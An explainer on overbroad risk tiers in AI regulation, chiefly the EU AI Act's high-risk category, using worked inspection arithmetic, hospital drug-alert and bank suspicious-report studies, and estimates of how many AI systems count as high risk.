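# Overbroad risk tiers in AI regulation and lab safety frameworks

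## What is a risk tier, and when is it too broad?

A risk tier is a category in a law or company policy that sets the duties for every system in it. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on a group of "high-risk" systems and requires little of the rest. The EU published the Act in July 2024, amended it in 2026 and expects it to take full effect in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Regulators of medical devices have sorted products into classes for decades. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own tiers, which require stronger safeguards for more capable models.

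Risk tiers are meant to apply the strictest checks to the most dangerous systems and spare everyone else the expense. This works only if the top tier contains roughly the right systems. It can include too many harmless systems, miss dangerous ones, or do both.

### Rules and standards

A risk tier is a rule that determines which other rules apply to an AI system. Lawyers call a command a rule if its content is fixed in advance, as with a speed limit, and a standard if its content is decided case by case, as with "drive safely." A legislature could use a standard instead of tiers by ordering every developer to take reasonable care and letting a regulator or court decide what that means for each system.

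In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), the economist Ehrlich and the legal scholar Posner treated the choice between precise rules and general standards as a problem of cost. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they cost money to draft and never cover exactly the conduct the lawmaker cares about. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Kaplow distinguished the two by whether their content is set before or after people act. Rules get their content beforehand, so they tend to cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more each time someone interprets or applies them.

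The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. If a rule costs F more to draft than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, then over n cases the rule is cheaper when n × s is greater than F, leaving errors aside. For example, using invented figures, a tier definition that costs €1.8 million more to draft than a standard and saves €9,000 of legal argument per system recovers its extra cost after 200 systems. A law that covers software across a whole continent will easily exceed that number. The case for a rule is weaker for the most advanced AI models, because only a handful of companies train them.

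Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A software company wants to know its duties before it builds a product. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), by the legal scholar Gil Gasiola, says that a company that cannot find out either complies with the stricter duties in case they apply or risks the penalties.

This certainty requires legislators to judge systems they have never seen. Gil Gasiola separates an abstract risk assessment, which a legislator makes for a whole type of system, from a concrete one, which a company makes for its own product in its own setting. Tiers rest mainly on abstract assessments. A legislator who writes "software that evaluates job applicants" cannot know how any particular program works, or whether anyone acts on its output.

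A long rule with many exceptions can fit its cases closely, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Kaplow distinguished the question of timing from that of a law's complexity, and he returned to precision as a separate problem in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). An overbroad tier may therefore need only a better definition, although a better definition usually takes longer to write and read.

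AI is unusually hard to define in law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), Schuett compared existing definitions of "AI" with the requirements for a good legal definition. He judged them highly over-inclusive and vague, and thought any definition of the term would be. The Act's definition of an AI system covers plenty of harmless software, and Gil Gasiola argues that imposing heavy duties on all of it would breach the EU's principle of proportionality. Since the definition cannot exclude this software, the tiers have to limit which systems carry heavy duties.

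### Overinclusive and underinclusive categories

A category is overinclusive when it includes systems that do not pose the risk it was written to address, and underinclusive when it excludes systems that do. These terms come from older arguments about equal treatment. *Generalizing Disability*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, traces their influence in American constitutional law to a 1949 article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, who considered overinclusion worse because it reaches "the innocent bystander". Safety regulators often have reason to consider underinclusion worse, since a dangerous product that escapes the rules can hurt people who had no say in the matter.

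Suppose a law puts all recruitment software in its top risk tier to keep people from being unfairly excluded from things they need.

| | Poses the risk | Does not pose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the tier** | A program that rejects job applicants and wrongly marks down one ethnic group (correctly included) | A program that converts CVs to a common file format (overinclusion) |
| **Outside the tier** | A program that rejects would-be tenants with the same bias (underinclusion) | A spam filter (correctly left out) |

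The two errors do not trade off neatly. This imaginary tier makes both, because it follows the sector and the danger does not.

A tier's error rates can't be inferred from its size alone. Suppose a market has 1,000 systems, 400 of them dangerous, and a tier covers 400 systems, including 380 of the dangerous ones. The tier covers 40% of the market, but only 5% of the systems in it are harmless, and it misses only 5% of the dangerous ones. In a second market of 1,000 systems, 20 are dangerous, and a tier of 50 systems includes 10 of them. That tier covers only 5% of the market, but 80% of the systems in it are harmless, and it misses half of the dangerous ones. The larger tier is much better on both measures. The share of AI systems in the EU's high-risk tier would therefore settle very little without an estimate of how many of those systems pose the risk.

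Whether a tier is too broad also depends on which risks it is meant to cover. The AI Act's high-risk rules exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so biased credit scoring clearly belongs under them. Someone who worries mainly about weapons may think it has no place in a top tier, because it will not help anyone build a weapon. Some complaints about overinclusion are therefore disagreements about what the law should be for.

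Even a sensible legislator will include some harmless systems in a risk tier. If the tier's duties cost €20,000 per system and would prevent €1 million of harm whenever a system turned out to be dangerous, a borderline group belongs in the tier once more than 2% of its systems are dangerous, even if all the others are harmless. This threshold is correct only if the cost of adding a system falls on that system alone. If each addition also takes an inspector's time away from other systems, the cost is higher and the tier should be smaller.

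### Breadth and strictness

A tier's breadth is how many systems it covers, and its strictness is how much it requires of each. People who complain about a "heavy" law often confuse the two, but excessive breadth and excessive strictness need different remedies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to reduce both the breadth and the strictness of its high-risk tier. Legislators conceded that the Act's definition of a "safety component" risked extending the high-risk label further than a risk-based approach could justify. They narrowed the definition to exclude components that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also relaxed the requirements, without moving any system out of its tier, by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified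 quality management system. The original Act allowed this only for the very smallest companies.

The worry about overbroad tiers is that they impose heavy duties on a large and mixed group. Other rules are only broad or only strict. The Act's AI literacy duty is broad but light. It covers providers and deployers of every kind of AI system, and since the amendments it only requires them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendments also added a narrow rule of the strictest kind, a ban on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

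### What a tier can follow

Rule-makers use different features to sort systems and products into risk tiers. The AI Act's high-risk tier depends mostly on use, so the same software can be high-risk when a university uses it to choose students but not when a shop uses it to choose window displays. Medical device law sorts by class of product, from simple items to implants that keep a patient alive. The most advanced AI models have no single use, so legislators have sorted them by the amount of computation used in training. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that the AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do.

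These features become known at different times. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts. It learns what a model can do only by testing it, and how the model is used may depend on a customer the developer has not met. Each feature is a stand-in for danger and can fail to match the actual danger in its own way.

### The AI Act's categories

The European Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four layers, from top to bottom: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Gil Gasiola argues that this is misleading. The "limited risk" layer consists of transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, which also apply to high-risk systems. These duties therefore run alongside the tiers, as do the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If the Act doesn't ban a practice, the system is high risk if it qualifies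 by either of two routes. Otherwise it is minimal risk, a leftover category with almost no mandatory duties. Scholars disagree on the number of levels. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) has three and *Bounding the Black Box* has four. Gil Gasiola also has four, but he replaces limited risk with a small group between high and minimal for systems that leave the high-risk tier through an exception. For nearly every company, the practical question is whether its system is high risk.

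*Article 6* of the Act sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers any system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product safety law requires an outside check before that product is sold. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator, counts 20 such product laws in the Act's Annex I, among them the laws on toys, machinery and medical devices. The second route is a list of uses in *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include watching students for cheating in exams, scoring people's credit, ranking emergency calls and assessing asylum applications. Under the Article 6(3) filter, a provider can take a system on this list out of the tier by declaring that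 it poses no significant risk.

A high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment before sale, while a minimal-risk system needs almost none of this. A few words in a definition can therefore determine whether a system needs a full compliance programme or only falls under a voluntary code of conduct. The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

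### Who does what

The Act places most obligations on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A firm that sells software for filtering job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the software to screen its applicants is a deployer.

Before sale, a system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. Providers do this themselves in seven of the eight areas on the Annex III list, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. In the eighth area, biometrics, providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out outside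 assessments. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body as well.

After an AI system is sold, a national regulator called a market surveillance authority is responsible for inspecting it and can order corrections or fines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this for some systems, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

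### Three claims about broad tiers

The case against an overbroad top tier rests on three claims. One, called dilution, is that each dangerous system gets less scrutiny because reviewers must divide the same amount of attention among more systems. This can be true only when the systems share reviewers, such as the staff of a notified body or a national regulator. It doesn't apply when a provider assesses its own product, because the provider uses its own staff.

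Box-ticking means producing the documents a rule requires without reducing the risk the rule is meant to address. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a critique of AI governance that draws on the study of complex systems, predicts something similar to box-ticking wherever regulators classify AI systems, with developers learning to build products "optimised for compliance rather than for systemic safety". Broad tiers supposedly encourage this because duties that cover exam monitoring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch have to be general, and general duties are easier to satisfy on paper.

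The last claim is that effort moves from making systems safer to arguing about which category they belong in. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a catalogue of ways around the AI Act, notes that a company's duties depend on whether it has a system or a general-purpose model, on the risk category, and on the company's role, all of which can be disputed. A firm might present an education product as a general-purpose model to escape the heavier high-risk duties. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* adds that companies can split up or rename a system to stay under a threshold while the harm remains much the same. But narrow tiers have boundaries too, and companies near them have the same reasons to argue. The claim counts against broad tiers in particular only if widening a tier increases the total number of disputes.

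## How could a wide top tier weaken scrutiny of the most dangerous systems?

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can show how dilution works. Suppose a market contains 100 dangerous systems among many thousands of harmless ones, and a regulator has the staff to inspect 200 systems a year. The legislature can choose a narrow top tier of 1,000 systems, which includes 80 of the dangerous ones, or a wide tier of 3,000, which includes 95. Assume that inspecting a dangerous system always reveals the danger and gets it fixed.

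If inspectors pick systems at random, 200 inspections cover 20% of the 1,000 systems in the narrow tier, so they can expect to find 16 of the 80 dangerous ones. In the wide tier, the same 200 inspections cover only 6.7% of the systems, so they can expect to find about 6 of the 95 dangerous ones. The regulator would therefore expect to find about 10 fewer dangerous systems with the wide tier, even though it covers 15 more.

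On average, 200 random inspections would find 16 dangerous systems in the narrow tier, where 8% are dangerous, and about 6 in the wide tier, where 3.2% are. If the number of inspections stays the same, adding any group with a smaller proportion of dangerous systems than the existing tier lowers the number found. Only 0.75% of the 2,000 systems added here are dangerous, but adding a group in which 5% were dangerous would also lower the number. Such a group could well deserve regulation, since at the costs in the earlier example, a group was worth covering if more than 2% of its systems were dangerous.

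Some reviewers have to examine every system instead of a sample, so a wider tier leaves them fewer hours for each one. A staff with 24,000 hours a year can spend 24 hours on each of 1,000 systems in a narrow tier, or 8 hours on each of 3,000 systems in a wide one. If 24-hour reviews catch 90% of the 80 dangerous systems in the narrow tier, they find 72. To find as many in the wide tier, which has about 95 dangerous systems, 8-hour reviews would have to catch 76%. That may be possible where the dangerous flaws are obvious, but it is unlikely where finding them takes days of testing.

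### When the wide tier does better

A competent regulator would not inspect at random. Suppose it is *w* times likelier to inspect any given dangerous system than any given harmless one. If *p* is the chance that it inspects a harmless system, then in the wide tier, with 95 dangerous and 2,905 harmless systems, its 200 inspections divide up as follows:

95 × *w* × *p* + 2,905 × *p* = 200

Solving for *p* and multiplying by 95 × *w* gives the number of dangerous systems found in the wide tier, 19,000*w* / (95*w* + 2,905). The same steps for the narrow tier give 16,000*w* / (80*w* + 920). When *w* is 5, inspectors find 61 dangerous systems in the narrow tier and 28 in the wide one. Better targeting helps in both tiers, so the wide tier doesn't catch up at first. Once *w* reaches about 7.7, inspectors find all 80 dangerous systems in the narrow tier and about 40 in the wide one. Better targeting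 then helps only in the wide tier, where inspectors find 80 when 19,000*w* = 80 × (95*w* + 2,905), or when *w* is about 20.

That would take considerable skill, because 40% of inspections would have to land on dangerous systems in a tier where only 3% of systems are dangerous. A regulator might manage it if dangerous systems drew complaints or came from a few known companies. It would struggle with harms that victims cannot see, such as a biased score that nobody discloses. Still, how inspectors choose systems can matter more than how wide the tier is. A regulator with a *w* of only 2.7 finds as many dangerous systems in the wide tier as a regulator choosing at random finds in the narrow one.

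The duties may also work without any inspection. Suppose they lead providers to fix a fraction *f* of the dangerous systems in the tier, and random inspection then finds its usual share of the rest. The totals are:

Narrow tier: 80*f* + 20% × 80 × (1 − *f*) = 16 + 64*f*

Wide tier: 95*f* + 6.7% × 95 × (1 − *f*) = 6.3 + 88.7*f*

These are equal when *f* is about 39%. Above that, the wide tier makes more systems safe, because applying the duties to 15 more systems outweighs the lost inspections.

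A larger budget can remove the effect entirely. If the budget triples along with the tier, 600 inspections cover 20% of the wide tier and find 19 dangerous systems, three more than in the narrow tier. About 505 inspections would be enough to match the narrow tier's result. A regulator that collected a fee for each system in the tier would get the extra money automatically, while one funded by a fixed annual grant would have to request it.

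| Dangerous systems found or fixed | Narrow tier (1,000) | Wide tier (3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random inspections | 16 | 6 |
| 200 inspections, *w* = 5 | 61 | 28 |
| 200 inspections, *w* = 20.4 | 80 | 80 |
| Duties fix half, then 200 random inspections | 48 | 51 |
| Inspections grow with the tier (200 and 600) | 16 | 19 |

These conditions affect one another. Some companies obey a duty only because an inspector might catch them. If the fine is €300,000, a company that ignores its duties can expect to lose €60,000 in the narrow tier, where the chance of inspection is 20%, and €20,000 in the wide one. If compliance costs €40,000, a company that cares only about money will comply in the narrow tier and risk the fine in the wide one. So *f* may itself fall as the tier grows. If the duties fix 50% of dangerous systems in the narrow tier, the wide tier loses its advantage once they fix less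 than 47% there.

The model also gives equal weight to every dangerous system. If the 15 that only the wide tier covers are the most dangerous of the 100, leaving them out could do more harm than diluting scrutiny does.

### Strict rules, and few of them

Limited capacity can affect an agency's rule-writing as well as its inspections. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst Mendeloff argued that American agencies regulated too few toxic substances partly because they regulated each one too strictly. He distinguished the strictness of regulation from its breadth, which he called extensiveness, and thought agencies should regulate more substances but each less strictly.

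His evidence on strictness came from estimates of what workplace standards cost per cancer death prevented. The arsenic and benzene standards cost the most, at $20.2 million and $18.9 million per death. The coke oven standard cost $4.5 million, and the standard for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, cost $3.5 million. For comparison, studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs implied that preventing a death was worth between $200,000 and $5 million. The asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 per death and accounted for almost 90% of the cancer deaths that the five standards would prevent.

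Those figures are averages, and the last reduction in exposure costs the most. The acrylonitrile standard cut exposure from 20 parts per million to 2, and Mendeloff thought that going from 3 to 2 probably cost at least twice the average for each death prevented. An agency that issued five standards a year, each cutting exposure by 50%, would therefore very likely spend less per life saved than one that issued a single standard cutting exposure by 95%.

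The agencies had issued few standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had covered 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding. Its sister research institute had recommended more than 30 other exposure limits that OSHA had not acted on. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had regulated four hazardous air pollutants under a law passed in 1970 and had dealt with only three of the 42 items on an official priority list for chemical testing.

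Mendeloff suggested several ways strictness could have caused this. OSHA usually sought the strictest standard that would survive in court, so each rule took more evidence and staff time. Industry sued over every major OSHA standard except the one for acrylonitrile, which did not push companies to the limit of what was technically feasible. The EPA had to protect the public with "an ample margin of safety" whatever the cost, which for a carcinogen could mean no exposure at all. It did not want to close whole industries or openly defy the law, and it took almost three years to set a standard for vinyl chloride after scientists found that it caused cancer in people. Political support for spending was also limited. Mendeloff guessed that many people who would let the government make an industry spend $1 billion a year to prevent 100 deaths would refuse $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although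 the price per death is the same.

He acknowledged that the agencies were also new, short of good scientists and unsure about the health effects, any of which could explain a backlog. He thought the conceptual argument was strong, but wrote that there was "a much weaker empirical case" that strictness had prevented substantial health benefits. His counts show that the agencies were slow, but not that they would have moved faster with milder rules.

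In *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this as one of several examples of self-defeating regulation, meaning rules that have the opposite of their intended effect. He also argued that strict rules for new products can increase total risk, because people keep older and more dangerous products for longer, and he thought that requiring very full disclosure could leave consumers less informed. Sunstein blamed such failures largely on legislators who did not anticipate how agencies and companies would adapt. He proposed better-designed regulation rather than less of it.

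Mendeloff's argument counts against a risk tier that is both wide and strict. He would support a wide tier with moderate duties, because he wanted agencies to cover more hazards and regulate each less strictly. The agencies he wrote about could choose how many hazards to regulate. When a legislature writes a long list and heavy duties into a statute, the regulator can't shorten the list, so it has to fall behind or check less carefully. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties fits this pattern, though it may have other causes.

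### Drug warnings in hospitals

Apart from staff and budgets, critics of wide tiers worry that people may stop taking a warning seriously when they see it everywhere. Hospitals have measured something similar with software that can warn a doctor when a newly ordered drug interacts badly with another drug the patient is taking. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one centre graded its alerts by severity and showed each grade differently. The researchers reviewed 71,350 inpatient alerts from February 2004 to February 2005, with 31,876 from the graded site and 39,474 from the ungraded one.

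Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the graded site and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% doesn't measure attention, because the software at the graded site blocked these orders with a "hard stop". The moderately severe alerts are more informative because doctors could override them at both sites, and they accepted 29% and 10% of these too. A likely reason, given in the slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, is that fewer alerts interrupted doctors at the graded site, so they had less "alert fatigue".

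A comparison of two hospitals can't establish that, because they may have differed in their staff, patients or other software, and the study has no data from before the graded site introduced its grades. Grading also meant that doctors were interrupted less often, could tell serious alerts from minor ones and could not ignore the worst, and any of these changes could have affected how they treated the other alerts. The study measured how doctors responded to alerts, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer patients were harmed.

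A later study isolated the effect of the number of alerts. In January 2014 a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore switched off its "intermediate" drug interaction alerts and kept only the "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before with the five months after, focusing on orders that triggered a single alert. Interaction alerts on these orders fell from 19,217 to 4,461. Doctors accepted 2.1% of them before the change and 3.9% after, so they still overrode about 96%.

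If doctors had shifted a fixed amount of attention to the severe alerts, the total number of alerts they accepted should have stayed about the same, but it fell from 398 to 175 after the change. Other warnings did not benefit either. Acceptance of alerts about duplicate prescriptions stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Even the small improvement may not be real, because the researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and doctors may always have accepted severe alerts more often. Earlier attempts to reduce the number of alerts had also produced inconsistent results.

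Doctors may also have good reason to ignore alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study of a large teaching hospital, counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the overrides were reasonable. The top category was too broad, because the software compared drugs over too long a period and didn't account for facts about the patient. A single combination of blood thinners produced half the alerts.

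The hospital evidence therefore only weakly supports the idea that removing milder cases restores attention to severe ones. The large differences appeared where the software showed doctors which alerts were serious and blocked the worst orders outright. A wide tier that ranked its systems by risk might keep people's attention better than a narrow one that treated them all alike.

### Suspicious transactions at banks

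Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models how this can go wrong. The bank knows more about its customers than the government does, but can't put everything it knows into a short report. In the model, the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one.

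Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its checks classify each transfer correctly 90% of the time. The checks will flag 1,080 transfers, of which 90 are laundering and 990 are false alarms. If the bank reports only these, one report in 12 concerns real laundering. The other 8,920 transfers look ordinary, but 10 of them are laundering. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $100, and that investigators uncover one in ten of the laundering transfers it did not report and fine it for each. Not reporting an ordinary-looking transfer then costs the bank, on average, 1/8,920 of the fine (10/8,920 × 1/10). If the fine exceeds about $890,000, this is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank does best to report every transfer. Only one report in 100 then concerns real laundering, the same rate investigators would find by picking transfers at random.

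With no fine, the bank would not check its customers at all. Prosecutions therefore rise with fines at first and then fall. The version published in 2011 sums up the decline as "more reports can mean less information".

Takáts found American data that fitted his argument, though he called the evidence scattered. Fines and restitution payments increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from deposit-taking banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 then declined, although estimates of laundering stayed roughly level. In 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury agency that collects the reports, complained that banks were filing defensively, whether or not a transaction was suspicious. Prosecutors' priorities could also have changed, particularly after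 the September 2001 attacks, and nobody can measure laundering well.

Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Paul O'Donoghue reported in AML Intelligence that about 22,000 such reports featured in FBI investigations in 2023, when banks and others filed 4.6 million. That is about one in 200, though other agencies also use the reports. Over two years, more than 87% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators recommended for prosecution had a related filing under the bank secrecy law. This shows that the filings reach investigators, but it is weaker evidence of their value than it seems, because the law also produces about 20 million routine reports of cash transactions a year, and many suspects would have a filing by chance.

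*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory more directly in Italy. It followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected by supervisors, and compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at similar banks that had no inspection. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. The share that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated as high risk hardly changed, whereas if banks had been crying wolf, the extra reports would have been mostly worthless. The journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), added data on what investigators did with the reports, and the increase again included useful ones.

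That means no dilution under random inspection, because an agency that can read only a fixed number of reports finds as many good ones as before if their proportion holds steady. Less reassuringly, the banks labelled a larger share of their own reports high risk after an inspection, but the intelligence unit's ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues could not tell whether the banks had become better at spotting risk or wanted to look as if they had.

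Supervisors did not choose banks at random, so some of the difference may come from which banks they visited. The result doesn't refute Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive, because pressure on Italian banks may not have reached that point. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) gives a less favourable reading of Italian data. It covers 2009 to 2012, after Italy began asking banks to use their own judgement about risk, and concludes that false alarms probably increased while missed cases fell, and that Italian bankers were likely to be crying wolf. The fall in missed cases is inferred from a theoretical model, since nobody can count the laundering that banks miss. The paper also cites earlier work that found fewer but better reports in the Netherlands after a similar reform, and more but worse ones in the United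 States. Banks seem to respond differently to the same kind of duty depending on how supervisors enforce it.

### How similar are AI regulators?

Doctors are a poor model for AI regulators because a doctor sees alerts in the middle of other work and decides within seconds. A market surveillance authority chooses its cases and may spend weeks on one, so its main limits are staff and information. It has little reason to start ignoring the label "high risk". Doctors are a better model for people who see the label often and in passing, such as a hospital or local council buyer who finds it on half the software for sale.

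Bank investigators are a closer match for AI regulators, because they work in an agency with limited staff and depend on private companies that know far more than they do. Takáts thought his model also applied to product warnings and auditors' reports, where leaving something out can bring a lawsuit and adding something useless does the author almost no harm. The documents AI companies give regulators have the same problem. A provider that fears a fine for omitting a risk has a strong reason to list every risk it can think of, and an inspector then has to work out which ones matter.

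Nervous banks file suspicious activity reports because each one costs them little, but declaring a system high risk commits a provider to a full compliance programme, which gives even a nervous provider a strong reason not to do it. Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report to discourage useless ones, and the AI Act's duties work like a very large fee of this kind. Companies are therefore unlikely to place many harmless systems in the top tier voluntarily. If the tier fills up with them, the main cause will be the legislature's definition.

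That leaves the AI regulator worse informed than the bank investigator in one respect. Even a poor bank report usually carries some information, because someone at the bank looked at a particular transaction and thought it odd. But a system can enter a legal tier because its type is on a list, without anyone having judged that system dangerous. To come close to the twentyfold targeting in the example, a regulator would have to learn which systems are dangerous from complaints, incident reports or its own tests.

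## How many AI systems does the EU AI Act treat as high risk?

The AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet count the systems subject to them. Researchers have instead estimated the high-risk share by checking lists of AI systems against the wording of the law. Their estimates range from 5% to 58%, largely because the researchers counted different things and treated doubtful cases differently.

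The lowest figure comes from the impact assessment that the European Commission published with its proposal for the Act in 2021. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of all AI applications to be high risk. It made this forecast three years before the Act's text was final, but later studies have compared their own figures with it.

### Software in ordinary companies

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, published an early check on the forecast. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten company departments such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. For each system, appliedAI asked whether it met the law's definition of AI, whether it fell within the law's scope, whether the law banned it and, if not, whether it was high risk.

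It classified 19 systems (18%) as high risk, 44 (42%) as low risk and one as possibly banned. The classification of the other 42 (40%) was unclear. The high-risk share was therefore between 18%, if all the unclear systems were low risk, and 58%, if they were all high risk.

Many of the unclear cases depended on the meaning of a few words. The law requires banks to look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether a bank's software for this counted as law enforcement "on behalf of a public authority". It also could not tell whether a program that predicts when a machine will need repair is a "safety component", since the program is often not part of the machine. After talking to European institutions, appliedAI thought most of the unclear cases could be low risk. It also assumed that companies in doubt would treat their systems as high risk to be safe. If both are right, more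 companies will treat their systems as high risk than the law requires.

The 18% also depends on which systems were in the library. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high risk, and none of the 14 marketing and sales systems was. The library held roughly equal numbers of systems from each department, and there is no reason to think the market is divided that way. Ten more human resources systems, nine of them high risk, would have raised the overall share from 18% to 24%.

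appliedAI worked from three drafts of the law, written between 2021 and 2022. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues also used a draft for their *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). The classification rules changed significantly before the Act passed, so neither study measures the tier that companies now face.

### A quarter of German AI startups

The largest count under the final Act is *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026 by the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe. It began with 628 German AI startups. A language model searched the web for descriptions of what each startup sold and found 2,451 uses of AI. Five other language models, or versions of them, then classified each use and gave reasons. The study used the most common answer, or the lower risk class if there was a tie. Two human reviewers checked the results and changed those they thought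 were wrong.

The institute could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, it found that 142 (25.4%) were high risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low risk. It concluded that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups" and that regulators would probably face more high-risk systems than they had planned for.

The 25.4% isn't directly comparable to the Commission's 5% to 15%, because the Commission estimated a share of applications and the institute counted companies. The institute classified each startup by its riskiest use, so a startup with one program for summarising documents and another for predicting patients' health would count as high risk, even though only the second program is.

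When companies sell several things, the share of companies with at least one high-risk use can be much larger than the share of uses that are high risk. The startups had about four uses each. If every startup had exactly four, and each use independently had a 7% chance of being high risk, the chance that a startup had at least one high-risk use would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. A high-risk share of 7% among uses, which is well within the Commission's range, could therefore produce the institute's result.

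Real startups specialise, so their uses are not independent. A company with one recruitment tool may well sell three more. If every use at the 142 startups were high risk, and those startups had the average number of uses, the high-risk share of uses would also be about 25%. The institute classified all 2,451 uses but published no overall share. Each of the 142 startups had at least one high-risk use, so the minimum share is 142 out of 2,451, or 5.8%. On this evidence, the Commission's forecast could be right or much too low.

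| Estimate | What it counts | Text of the law | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | All AI applications (forecast) | Proposal | 5–15% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 company systems | Drafts | 18%, or up to 58% with unclear cases |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 559 startups, by riskiest use | Final Act | 25.4% |
| Minimum implied by the same study | 2,451 uses | Final Act | At least 5.8% |

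The startup figure has other weaknesses. It would be 23% of all 628 startups if none of the 69 unclassified ones were high risk, and 34% if all of them were. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) filter, which lets providers take some listed systems out of the tier, because there was no official guidance on how to apply it, so the count is too high by an unknown amount. Startups joined the original list by applying or being nominated, mostly by investors and technology companies, so they may not resemble other firms that build AI.

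The models classified 197 startups as high risk. Human reviewers removed 55 of them and added none. There may have been none to add, but the reviewers were checking answers that the models had already given and justified, which makes it easier to miss an error that the models shared. The institute reports that its tool was 89.6% accurate, but it treated the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, so this figure measures how often the reviewers accepted the models' answers.

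Some uses were hard to classify even for people who knew the law. For example, shift-planning software might be low risk if it uses expected customer numbers but high risk if it uses employees' characteristics, and a startup's website may not show which it uses.

The Bavarian digital ministry funded the study as part of a programme that helps companies comply with the Act. The minister had written a foreword to the 2023 study and called some of its results "alarming". The institute recommended delaying the high-risk and transparency duties, using fines only as a last resort, and giving regulators more staff and expertise. A large share of high-risk systems supports all three recommendations equally. The institute published its code and the instructions it gave the models, so other researchers can check the work.

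### When a general chatbot counts as high risk

Anyone who counts high-risk systems needs to know what each system is for. A chatbot can draft a birthday message or rank job applicants, and ranking job applicants is on the Annex III list. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, deals with this problem.

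The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended and the system is high risk. The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the disclaimed uses.

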